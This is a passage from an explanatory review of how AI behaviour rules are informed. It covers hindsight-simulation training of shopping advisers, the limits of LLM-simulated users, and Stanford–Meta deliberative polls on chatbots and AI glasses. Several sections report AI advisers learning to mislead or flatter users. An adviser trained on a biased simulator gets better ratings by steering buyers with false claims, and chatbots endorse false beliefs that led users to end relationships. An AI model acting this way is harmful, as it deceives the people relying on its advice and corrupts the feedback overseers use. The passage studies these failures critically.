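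Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, supplied the feedback that trained the advisers, rather than people. It played the shoppers, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two shops had given better service, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. When the researchers collected ratings from these simulated shoppers, the instructions defined 1 as the score for a chatbot that gave misleading or incorrect information, so a simulated shopper that lowered its rating after discovering a false claim was following instructions. The 200 people provide the only direct evidence of how human ratings change.

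### When an inaccurate world model does harm

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the world model is inaccurate, because the world model's errors don't depend on what the adviser tells the user and so don't reward it for distorting its answers. To test this, they replaced the large world model with the adviser's own, weaker model. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the -0.71 with immediate ratings.

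The argument holds for a given purchase. If a shopper is going to buy television B anyway, the adviser gains nothing by praising it, because the simulated outcome will be the same. But the adviser can also influence which television the shopper buys, and the world model may be wrong about some purchases and right about others. Suppose that a satisfied buyer counts as +1 and a dissatisfied one as -1. The simulator predicts that 80% of people who buy phone X will be satisfied, when only 40% really will, and correctly predicts 60% for phone Y:

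| | Simulated value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Phone X | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 = -0.2 |
| Phone Y | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

An adviser trained on these simulations gets better ratings by steering people to X. If a false claim about X persuades more people to buy it, training will favor the false claim. The shop was an easy test in this respect, because its world model only had to check whether a listed item met a stated requirement. A world model that predicts how a career change will turn out could consistently err in favor of some choices.

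Some simulations can't exclude the adviser's words. If a chatbot drafts a message to someone's estranged brother, the world model needs that message to predict his reply. The chatbot could then learn to write messages that the world model wrongly predicts will go well.

A simulation can also end too soon. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers $N$ steps, what happens afterwards can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

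$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst results possible in one step, and $\gamma$ is the weight that each step has relative to the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the results of a step range from 0 to 1, the largest possible total is 10. After 10 steps, the part that people haven't seen could still be worth 3.1, and after 50 steps only 0.05. The bound is reassuring for a long simulation, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the steps that people do see.

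Even an accurate outcome can leave out what would have happened after a different choice. In one failure the researchers report, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A (\$950) and B (\$770) had them, and there was no information about C's racks (\$584). The adviser trained with hindsight told the shopper that only A was suitable. The shopper bought A, paid \$180 more than necessary, and would have found that the racks were adjustable, as promised.

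This adviser had learned from "partial hindsight", in which shoppers see limited information about the outcome. The researchers also tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything, so a shopper would have learned about B. Revealing everything is possible with a list of three dishwashers, but people making real decisions rarely get complete information about the alternatives.

### If ratings also train the simulator

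In the hindsight method, ratings are supposed to change only the adviser. Suppose a developer also used them to train the world model. If a shopper has bought a television without 8K, an accurate simulation leads to a low rating, while one that falsely shows 8K leads to a high rating, so training would reinforce the false simulation. Satisfaction would rise without the advice improving, which is the original problem, except that the false hopes would now come from the simulation as well as the conversation.

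A simulator could accidentally come to favor outcomes that satisfy users over accurate ones. If one model both gives advice and simulates the outcomes, training it to give better advice may also change its predictions, so the developer should run the simulations on a separate copy that is not updated. A company could also cause the problem without any training, by trying several simulators and keeping the one that produces the highest satisfaction.

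Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. They wrote about governments, but the argument applies equally well to a shop that simulates how happy its customers will be. The shop could check its simulator against real returns, and an outsider could confirm that it did.

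### Trying out a rule before adopting it

People who write rules for AI systems can see one consequence of a rule without a world model by giving the rule to a chatbot and reading its replies. The participants in OpenAI's ranking exercise couldn't do this. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem from observations of 19 workshops, in which nine mental health experts drafted rules for OpenAI without a model that followed their draft. One expert said that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize," and wanted to know what would happen when the rules were applied.

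The researchers then built PolicyPad, a shared document next to a chatbot that follows the document's instructions. Users can change a rule, regenerate the chatbot's reply to a sample conversation and compare it with the earlier one. Twenty-two experts in mental health and law tried it in eight small groups. One group of lawyers decided that a chatbot should answer questions about what a person can do, but refer the person to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Experts in several groups noticed judgmental language in the replies, wrote rules against it and saw the replies improve.

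Each group also wrote part of its policy in a simpler editor. Of the statements written in PolicyPad, 40 (51.9%) contained something not found in OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude or an earlier set of legal principles, compared with 10 (18.2%) of those written in the simpler editor. Seeing the chatbot's behavior can't explain this difference, because the simpler editor had the same chatbot. PolicyPad added built-in sample conversations, a way to discuss them together, a checklist for good rules and AI-generated suggestions.

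When a group edited a reply, a language model proposed a rule that would produce similar replies, and some of the new ideas may have come from these proposals. The groups accepted every proposal. One expert said they liked the proposals even when they weren't quite right, because they prompted other ideas. Deciding which statements were new was partly subjective. Language models filtered the statements first, and the two researchers who judged the rest agreed only moderately before discussing them (a kappa of 0.41). Experts from other groups rated the policies from the two editors as equally important and agreed with them equally.

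The sample conversations probably influenced the policies as well. Each group had only five per task, and Feng and colleagues point out that the samples can steer discussion toward the topics they happen to depict. Two groups could watch the same chatbot follow the same rule and form different opinions because they had tested it on different conversations. To measure the effect of seeing the behavior itself, researchers would have to compare groups that can test their rules with groups that can't.

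The experts also saw only what the chatbot would write, not what happened to the person reading it. One group wanted short, direct replies for users in severe distress. They could check that the replies became shorter, but not whether more people would call a crisis line.

Studies that go further usually simulate people. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used stories about harms from AI, such as political manipulation, set about five years in the future. A language model rewrote each story as if certain policies were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public, then scored how severe and widespread the harm was in each version. The 31 possible measures against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers used an algorithm to search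 for good combinations.

Barnett and colleagues state that their scores reflect perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they recommend using the method to decide which policies deserve closer study. This caution is necessary because a model that rewrites a story to include a policy against manipulation may make the manipulation milder whether or not the policy would work. A person who prefers the policy after reading the new story is responding to the effects the model wrote into it, which may differ from the policy's real effects.

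Luo and colleagues add that such simulations are difficult to check because nobody can observe the effects of an alternative that wasn't chosen, such as a law a government didn't adopt. AI developers, however, can often apply two versions of a rule to random groups of users and compare the results. This works for testing the wording of a safety message, but it can't measure effects that appear only when everyone uses the same system.

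### How closely language models imitate people

A simulated outcome usually includes what people would do next, which a language model often has to simulate. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated shopper by having 30 people compare two shops in each of ten scenarios. The model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten and matched people's actions, such as buying or leaving, 95% of the time.

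The 100% match is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that matches the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time. The majority choice also doesn't show how much people disagreed, since it is the same whether 16 or all 30 of them preferred a shop. Predicting individuals' choices is much harder. In the 2026 paper *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest with 61.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

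Language models have also done poorly at predicting what groups prefer when there is no stated requirement to check. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 29 studies in which organizations had asked people to choose between designs, mostly for websites and apps. Across 78 choices and 2,073 participants, GPT 4.1 picked the participants' favorite 53% of the time and GPT 5.2 did so 65% of the time, an improvement that could be due to chance. Newer models may do better. The simulated votes were also spread more evenly than the real ones, so a designer who relied on them would often have thought people had no clear favorite.

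Simulated users are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents for the same kinds of tasks. The simulated users cooperated too readily, showed little realistic frustration and gave consistently more positive feedback. Simulated users with this bias would probably underreport regret, which hindsight ratings are meant to detect.

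*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated how often AI agents succeed with Americans on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Developers therefore can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, found another uneven error by comparing simulated customers with real ones. A Chinese matchmaking service had used an AI sales agent in 2,790 conversations, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the beginning of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. Another model rated both from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Among the customers who didn't pay,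 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones.

Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested reduced the average error but not the difference between the two groups, because it then made the eventual buyers too reluctant. The error also makes pushy sales tactics look more effective than they are. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones.

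Chen argues that earlier tests missed this because they assigned participants goals, such as booking a particular flight, so participants never had to decide whether they wanted a flight. The shopping study has the same limitation, because its participants could reject everything in the shop as unsuitable but couldn't decide that they didn't need a television.

These errors weaken the argument that an inaccurate simulation gives the adviser no incentive to mislead. The simulated shopper reads the whole conversation, so its errors, unlike the world model's, can depend on what the adviser writes. According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), changing what a simulated person is told may also change the language model's implicit assumptions about who that person is. For example, detailed technical advice might lead the model to simulate a more knowledgeable shopper, who would have been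 happier with the purchase anyway.

The paper suggests checking for this with outcomes that the change couldn't have affected. For example, if a simulated shopper's childhood hobbies depend on which advice they received, the two groups are not comparable. Specifying each simulated person's relevant characteristics in advance reduced the problem substantially.

Training the simulator on data from real people also helps. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a language model playing the user was no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons, while one trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58%. On a separate benchmark, using a larger simulator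 improved the assistant only if the simulator had been trained on real messages. The difference was greatest for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and negligible for mathematics and coding, which usually have a correct answer. A simulator good enough for checking a television's resolution may therefore be inadequate for advice that depends on what the user wants.

### Ratings after real outcomes

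Studies that follow people after they have acted on AI advice avoid the problems of simulation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to different conversations. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Yet the advice did not significantly improve long-term well-being compared with casual conversation. The follow-up came after two weeks, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, so the study could not have detected benefits that take months to appear. A developer who judged the advice by whether people followed it would have counted three-quarters of the advice conversations as successes.

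When several advisers contribute to one result, people also have to work out which of them was wrong. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studied this in six games where AI advisers made recommendations at each decision. After each game, participants rated how much they trusted each adviser and identified when it had been wrong. As the title indicates, they assigned errors in a biased way. People can't tell from a final score which recommendation caused it, so their hindsight ratings may reward or punish the wrong adviser.

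People may also fail to see that an outcome was bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which users had acted on what a chatbot told them. Some sent messages that the chatbot wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Others adopted false beliefs that the chatbot endorsed and ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of this second group still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. The researchers could see regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so some people may have changed their minds later.

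In the shopping study, the researchers told every buyer whether the television met the requirement, but nobody told these users that there was no conspiracy. Even after experiencing the consequences of the advice, they would probably have rated it highly, and those ratings would have trained the chatbot to endorse more beliefs of the same kind.

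## Deliberative polls and what moves opinion in them

The effects of a general rule, such as one on whether chatbots may use people's past conversations, depend on how millions of people and companies respond. That makes the rule harder to check than a chatbot's claim about a television's features, which a shopper can verify. Deliberative polls ask people for their opinion on such questions, give them information, opposing arguments and time for discussion, and then ask again.

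### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method and directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the polls on AI described here. A typical online poll has six steps:

1. A polling firm recruits people who resemble the population in characteristics such as age, gender and education. They answer a questionnaire before receiving any information.
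2. Participants read or watch a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals by video in groups of about ten. An automated moderator limits each turn to 45 seconds, encourages quiet members to speak and steps in if somebody is uncivil.
4. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a session for everyone.
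5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again.
6. A control group answers both questionnaires but takes no part in the event.

In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues argue that the final answers represent what the whole public would think if it considered the issue under good conditions. Ordinary polls can't show this, because most people have little reason to study a policy that their single vote will hardly affect.

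The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if participants change their minds, many people outside the event will disagree with the result and won't feel that it represents them. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the sample stands for everybody, including those who never deliberate. They also hope that news coverage will spread the participants' reasons, and that automated moderators will eventually let far more people take part. Lafont's objection still matters to a company that adopts the result, since most of its users will hold the opinion that participants held before deliberating.

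### What changed in Meta's 2023 forum

Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum on chatbots over a weekend in October 2023. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people in control groups. Participants discussed 38 proposals, and rated most of them from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, compare the changes in the two groups using a difference in differences:

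$$(\text{participants after} - \text{participants before}) - (\text{controls after} - \text{controls before}).$$

The calculation removes any change that would have happened anyway, for example because of the news or because people had already thought about the questions once. One of the clearest results concerned a proposal to let chatbots use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them:

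| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favor before | 41.6% | 33.7% | 44.9% | 43.7% |
| In favor after | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| Change in participants' average rating | -1.06 | -0.91 | -0.70 | -0.97 |
| Change in controls' average rating | +0.09 | -0.45 | -0.21 | -0.37 |
| Difference in differences | -1.15 | -0.46 | -0.49 | -0.60 |

The difference was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. In Spain and the United States, supporters outnumbered opponents before the event but were outnumbered afterwards. The American control group, which had no briefing or discussion, moved more than a third as far as the participants, so the participants' answers alone would exaggerate the event's effect.

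Participants also became more supportive of using past conversations, as long as people knew about it and could see and delete their history. Support rose from 67.3% to 78.0% in the United States and from 74.6% to 87.8% in Spain. Compared with the controls, the increase was significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States.

Most opinions moved much less. Chang and colleagues tested 36 proposals in each of four countries and report 30 significant differences in 144 comparisons: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold, so the forum clearly had effects. But on most questions, participants didn't move detectably more than people who had stayed at home.

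One such question for Americans was whether chatbots should offer romantic relationships. Before the event, 67.6% wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, and 72.8% did afterwards, but the average rating barely changed. Chang and colleagues count unchanged opinions as results too, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments.

The German results show how much depends on the control group. German participants' average support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69. Taken alone, this was one of the forum's most statistically convincing changes. But support also fell by 0.50 in the German control group, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

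The opposite happened with a proposal that chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. It had Germany's largest difference in differences, 1.01, but the participants' rating rose by only about half a point, while the controls' rating fell by 0.53. The two groups had also started 0.7 points apart, so the apparent effect may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, compared with three or fewer in each of the other countries.

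### New opinions and changed opinions

Some of the movement came from people who had no opinion at first. Before the forum, 23.5% of American participants answered "don't know" about whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role. Only 12.9% did afterwards. Support rose from 42.7% to 58.3%, but opposition fell only from 22.3% to 19.6%, so much of the new support probably came from people forming an opinion for the first time.

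That is useful if the discussion helped people work out what they cared about. It would be less useful if they felt they ought to have an opinion after a weekend of discussion, because their second answer could then be a non-attitude.

The same pattern appeared in a forum on AI wearables that Meta and the lab held in November 2025 with 319 Americans. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports these changes in their opinions of AI glasses:

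| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | +1.30 |
| There should be no rules for using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | -1.04 |
| The glasses should decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | -0.76 |
| They should record only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | +0.65 |
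| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | +0.20 |
| They should decide when to record, but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | +0.04 |

The last two changes in the average rating were not significant. Support for government control rose by 7.3 percentage points, but the share of people without an opinion fell by 7.4 points and opposition barely changed.

Opinion can also shift when the percentage in favor barely changes. After discussion, support for glasses that automatically determine when to record fell by only 2.2 points, while opposition rose by 18 points, from 54.7% to 72.7%. Most of the difference came from declines in "don't know" and neutral answers.

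The lab had a control group for this forum but reports only its starting opinions, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of the event from other changes. But asking people twice probably doesn't explain the largest shifts alone, because in the 2023 forum no control group's average rating moved by as much as 0.6 points on any proposal.

### Other deliberations on AI

An October 2024 forum was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for people as well as answer their questions. It had around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of around 1,000. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the research center that houses the lab, participants considered 19 proposals. They wanted to choose whether an agent remembered their behavior, instead of having this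 on by default. They also preferred agents that asked clarifying questions before answering.

After the event, fewer participants agreed that proactive agents were intrusive or that people would feel less lonely with AI. In the 2023 forum, however, agreement that chatbots would reduce loneliness rose by 5.7 points in the United States and 10.6 in Spain. The countries and the technology were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that deliberation has no fixed effect on how people feel about AI, even when the same lab runs the event.

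A year later, the lab held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares 202 participants from across the country with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. If half of 52 randomly chosen people support a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so only a large shift in the Colorado group would be distinguishable from chance.

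In November 2025, several companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal, took part in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the views of the 503 participants from the United States and India. They favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Participants also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that they did not want agents to infer their culture from location or language.

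These two accounts give final opinions but not earlier ones. Many people would probably want to approve a payment before an agent makes it even if they had never attended a forum, so we can't tell from the findings how much the deliberation contributed. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

### Shifts on contested political issues

Few people have firm opinions about AI glasses, which may make those opinions easy to change. America in One Room was a harder test. In September 2019, it brought together a sample of American registered voters to discuss the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy, according to Participedia. Fishkin and colleagues cite it as evidence that discussion can bring the average positions of Democrats and Republicans closer, even on highly polarized issues.

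Its 2021 successor covered climate and energy and used the online platform with the automated moderator. The 962 participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always in favor of doing more about climate change. Majorities of Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases, though most remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants.

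That rate is hard to compare with the 30 significant results out of 144 in Meta's 2023 forum, because the climate poll measured changes over time, while the forum measured changes relative to a control group. The climate poll also had more than twice as many participants as the forum had in any one country, so it could detect smaller shifts. Still, the results make it unlikely that deliberation changes opinions only on subjects people have never thought about.

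### Separating the briefing from the discussion

A control group that stays at home can show that the event changed opinions, but not which part of it did. Unlike the controls, participants read a briefing, talk with strangers, hear experts and know that a company or government may use their answers.

If the briefing were responsible for most of the change, developers could send people a document and skip the discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's poll California Considers could test this because it had two control groups, one that watched the video briefing and one that did not. For example, if support for a proposal rose by 1 point in the group that didn't watch the video, 4 points in the group that did and 10 points among participants, the briefing would account for 3 points, and the discussion, the experts and the rest of the event would account for another 6.

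Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found another way to separate the effect of discussion from the effects of being invited and briefed in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). They studied a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, about expanding a local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and half discussed revenue sharing first. After the first discussion, everyone had been invited and briefed in the same way but had discussed only one topic, so any difference between the halves came from the discussion itself.

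The discussion changed opinions about the airport only slightly and opinions about revenue sharing much more. The airport was already a prominent local issue, unlike revenue sharing, so most people had probably heard the main arguments about it before they arrived. For most participants, rules for AI agents are likely to resemble revenue sharing, so discussion could change their opinions a lot. The result could also depend more on who happens to be in the group and what they say.

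In knowledge tests at the wearables forum, the share of people who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But the share who could correctly say what kind of data language models use barely rose, from 12.0% to 13.4%. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified terms but did not necessarily improve people's understanding of how AI works.

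These gains in knowledge don't show that learning caused the changes of opinion. A participant might come to oppose automatic recording because a group member described being filmed without permission, and separately learn what a hallucination is. The questionnaires would have to ask what people expected to happen under each proposal, as well as whether they supported it, to show whether such a story changed their beliefs or only their values or attention.

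### Whether people change places

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for a sign that people reconsider their views individually instead of all drifting in the same direction. They call it opinion mixing, and it depends on how far people change places when ranked from the least to the most supportive. Suppose three people rate a proposal before a discussion, and there are two possible results:

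| | Before | After: same order | After: two change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Carla | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The final ratings are 4, 6 and 7 in both cases, so the average and the amount of disagreement are identical. But in the first case everyone keeps their place, while in the second Ana overtakes Ben. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing each pair of people:

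$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It is 3/3 = 1 in the first case and (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 in the second. Lower values mean more mixing. (This version leaves out ties, which are common when hundreds of people use an 11-point scale.)

Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to the 2023 forum and to an earlier Meta forum held in 32 countries in 2022. Participants changed places more than controls on 93% of the questions in 2023 and 97% in 2022. They also moved slightly more from extreme positions towards the average. Controls came to agree more with one another just from answering twice, while participants ended up closer together on some questions and further apart on others.

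The researchers suggest that the reordering reflects people who reconsidered their opinions after hearing arguments and evidence, but random answers would also reorder people. The kidney studies found that people often reverse close decisions without any new information. The control groups account for the usual randomness, but not for any that the event added, for instance by tiring participants with a weekend of discussion. Asking participants the same questions twice after the event would help tell these explanations apart. If they had reconsidered their views, the new order should stay much the same, while random changes would produce a different order each time.

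The same paper examined what people said in a third event, a 2021 deliberation involving 38 American colleges and universities. Language models labeled 6,232 statements from 116 discussions. They recorded whether each statement supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified it and whether it added anything new. Three patterns emerged:

- Groups that voiced more support for a proposal tended to shift further towards it. The pattern was only slightly weaker among people who had not spoken about the proposal.
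- The link was stronger in groups whose members gave better justifications, such as examples and anecdotes.
- Introducing new information did not strengthen the link in the same way.

The result for silent members is informative because it can't come only from people announcing that they had already changed their minds. But the event had no control group, and the researchers did not assign arguments at random, so they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. For example, a briefing that impressed a group's members could lead them both to speak well of a proposal and to shift towards it.

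Even if good justifications persuade people, those justifications aren't necessarily accurate. An anecdote, like the film of one patient with dementia, can persuade people without being typical.

### How long the changes last

In the 2022 and 2023 forums, participants answered the second questionnaire after the final expert session, so their answers describe their opinions when the arguments were freshest. The dementia trial, by contrast, included a follow-up after six weeks.

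The best evidence that a deliberative poll has lasting effects concerns voting. Fishkin and colleagues found that face-to-face deliberation affected how people intended to vote in a presidential election a year later. The effect was indirect. Deliberation seemed to make people more engaged as citizens, and more engaged people connected their views on policy with their vote. This estimate relies on the assumption that nothing else explains both the engagement and the vote. People can also stay more engaged in politics without keeping every opinion from the event.

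A year after the 2021 climate poll, the researchers surveyed both the participants and the control group again. The control group is important because many other things can change opinions over a year. In Meta's forums, the share of American participants who said, before deliberating, that AI had a positive impact on their lives fell from 49.8% in 2023 to 38.2% in 2025. Deliberation in 2025 then raised the share by 9 points, less than the 11.6-point fall between the two forums. A developer who relied on the 2023 results in 2025 would have been using the considered opinions of a public that had since become more skeptical.

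### Who turns up

The 2023 forum lost people at every stage of recruitment:

- About 16,300 people answered the first survey.
- 5,476 of them said they were interested in taking part.
- The researchers invited 3,974 of those and assigned the rest to the control group.
- 1,545 took part, which is 38.9% of those invited and 9.4% of everyone surveyed.

Chang and colleagues weighted the answers so that the participants matched the population in age, gender and education, and describe the results as generalizable to each country. Weighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured, such as how much people enjoy discussing technology with strangers. Someone who spends a weekend in a discussion may be more willing than most to change their mind.

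The controls had also said they were interested, which makes the comparison with participants fairer. But 73.8% of the controls completed the study, about twice the share among people invited to the event. Even if random assignment had created two identical groups, the people who remained could differ. This may help explain the German results, where the groups started with different opinions on more than a third of the proposals.

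Comparing the groups' earlier opinions, as Chang and colleagues did, is a good check, and the results were reassuring in the other three countries. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because two people who start with the same opinion can respond differently to the same argument. Fishkin's claim holds only if the other 90% of the public would respond to a discussion roughly as the participants did. Researchers could test this by paying a random subset of reluctant people much more to attend and checking whether their opinions shifted the same way.

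### Who writes the arguments and pays for the event

Participants can raise any argument in their groups, but everyone begins with the same list of pros and cons. Whoever writes the list can make some consequences more prominent than others without saying anything false. Review by an advisory committee reduces this risk. The Industry-Wide Forum's reviewers included academics and nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

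Experts can judge whether a list of arguments is balanced, but they can't know what people would have thought after reading a different balanced list. The lab could find out by having two committees write separate briefings and giving each to half the groups. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the choice of arguments would matter less. In the wearables forum, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

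The proposals also limit which opinions participants can express. For AI glasses in public, participants could say that individuals, companies, governments or the AI assistant should decide how people use them, or that there should be no rules, but they did not rate a proposal to keep the glasses out of public places altogether. In the 2023 forum, several proposals came in pairs that differed mainly in whether the user was informed. After deliberation, 18.7% of participants in the United States supported making chatbots as humanlike as possible even if users did not know, compared with 51.7% if users did know. People may care deeply about being informed, but seeing the two versions together also draws attention to that difference.

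These choices are more sensitive when a company sponsors the forum. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and its business benefits if people become more comfortable with AI. In all ten national samples from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 forums, more people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after the event than before. The increase ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey.

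The briefing may have been too favorable, but another plausible explanation is that some participants tried a chatbot and found it more useful than they expected. The share of Americans in the 2023 forum who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. Participants also turned against the use of their conversations without their knowledge and against having no rules for AI glasses in public, so they did not simply adopt positions that suit technology companies.

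A sponsor can still influence the result by choosing the questions. Participants may want more control over a product but never be asked whether the company should make it. Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin holds the trademark on the name Deliberative Polling, and the lab receives any fees from it. Publishing the control groups' answers for every forum, as Chang and colleagues did for 2023, would make it easier for outsiders to check the results.

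### Whether groups become more extreme

Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already favored, which researchers call group polarization. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Cass Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade had people in two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups in liberal Boulder became more liberal and groups in conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, so the two cities' views moved further apart. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

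Unlike this experiment, deliberative polls mix people with different views, provide arguments for both sides and let experts answer questions, which should help. But the wider evidence is inconclusive. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, in which about as many papers found that polarization increased as found that it decreased.

Group polarization could explain a pattern in the wearables forum's results. Of the 16 statistically significant changes in average ratings, 12 were away from the midpoint of the scale, in the direction participants already leaned. For example, people who disliked the idea of having no rules at work or school disliked it more afterwards, and people who wanted to control their own recordings wanted that control more.

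This pattern has more favorable explanations. The better arguments may have been on the side that most people already took. People who answer at random, or choose the middle because they have no opinion, also pull the average towards the midpoint, so the average will move away from it when they start to answer carefully.

The 2023 forum provides evidence against polarization as a general explanation. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the average rating for using past conversations without telling people fell from slightly above the midpoint to well below it. If discussion had only amplified the initial leaning, the ratings would have risen.

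Results from individual groups would be a better test for polarization than national averages. If polarization is at work, each group should move further toward the side that most of its members favored at the start. The link Goyal and colleagues found between what a group says and how its members shift is compatible with this. Polarization would also mean that two groups with the same briefing could reach different conclusions because they had different members. With 116 groups, many of these differences will cancel out in the average, but a company that consulted only one or two groups could get an unusual result.

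### Arguments about consequences

Most participants in these polls hear what might happen under a proposal but don't see it happen. They may learn from a briefing that AI glasses could record strangers or help a blind person read a sign, but not how often each would occur, because nobody has tried the proposed rule on a large scale. The lab suggests that firsthand experience with wearables would help people understand the possibilities better.

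The wearables forum asked participants to imagine a future in which many people wear AI glasses. Their answers hardly differed from those about the present. After deliberation, 85.5% wanted today's glasses to record only when directed, and 82.6% wanted the same of glasses in ten years' time. Participants may have a firm view about controlling their own devices. One sentence about the future may also have been too little to make them picture living among other people's cameras.

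More concrete examples may have a larger effect. One deliberative poll on AI in public services covered specific uses, including refugee placement, welfare-to-work programs, and parole decisions. Support increased after participants learned about these uses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. A specific case can replace a vague fear with an accurate idea of what a system does, but the result may again depend on which cases the organizers choose.

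Deliberative polls could include evidence about outcomes as well as arguments. Organizers could let some groups test a chatbot that follows the proposed rule, as the experts did with PolicyPad, and show others how often the rule led to each outcome in a trial. Comparing these groups with a third set that received only the usual briefing would show whether seeing consequences changes opinions people have already formed through discussion.

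## How conversations with AI systems shift opinions, compared with deliberation

A deliberative poll needs a briefing, a panel of experts and a weekend of people's time. A chatbot can explain the likely effects of a proposal to one person in ten minutes, so AI developers may come to rely on chatbots to do this when they ask the public how AI systems should behave. The chatbot would then influence the answers it helps to collect. Researchers have measured how much conversations with chatbots change people's opinions, both when the chatbot only discusses a topic and when it has instructions to persuade.

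### Chatbots and deliberative polls on the same proposals

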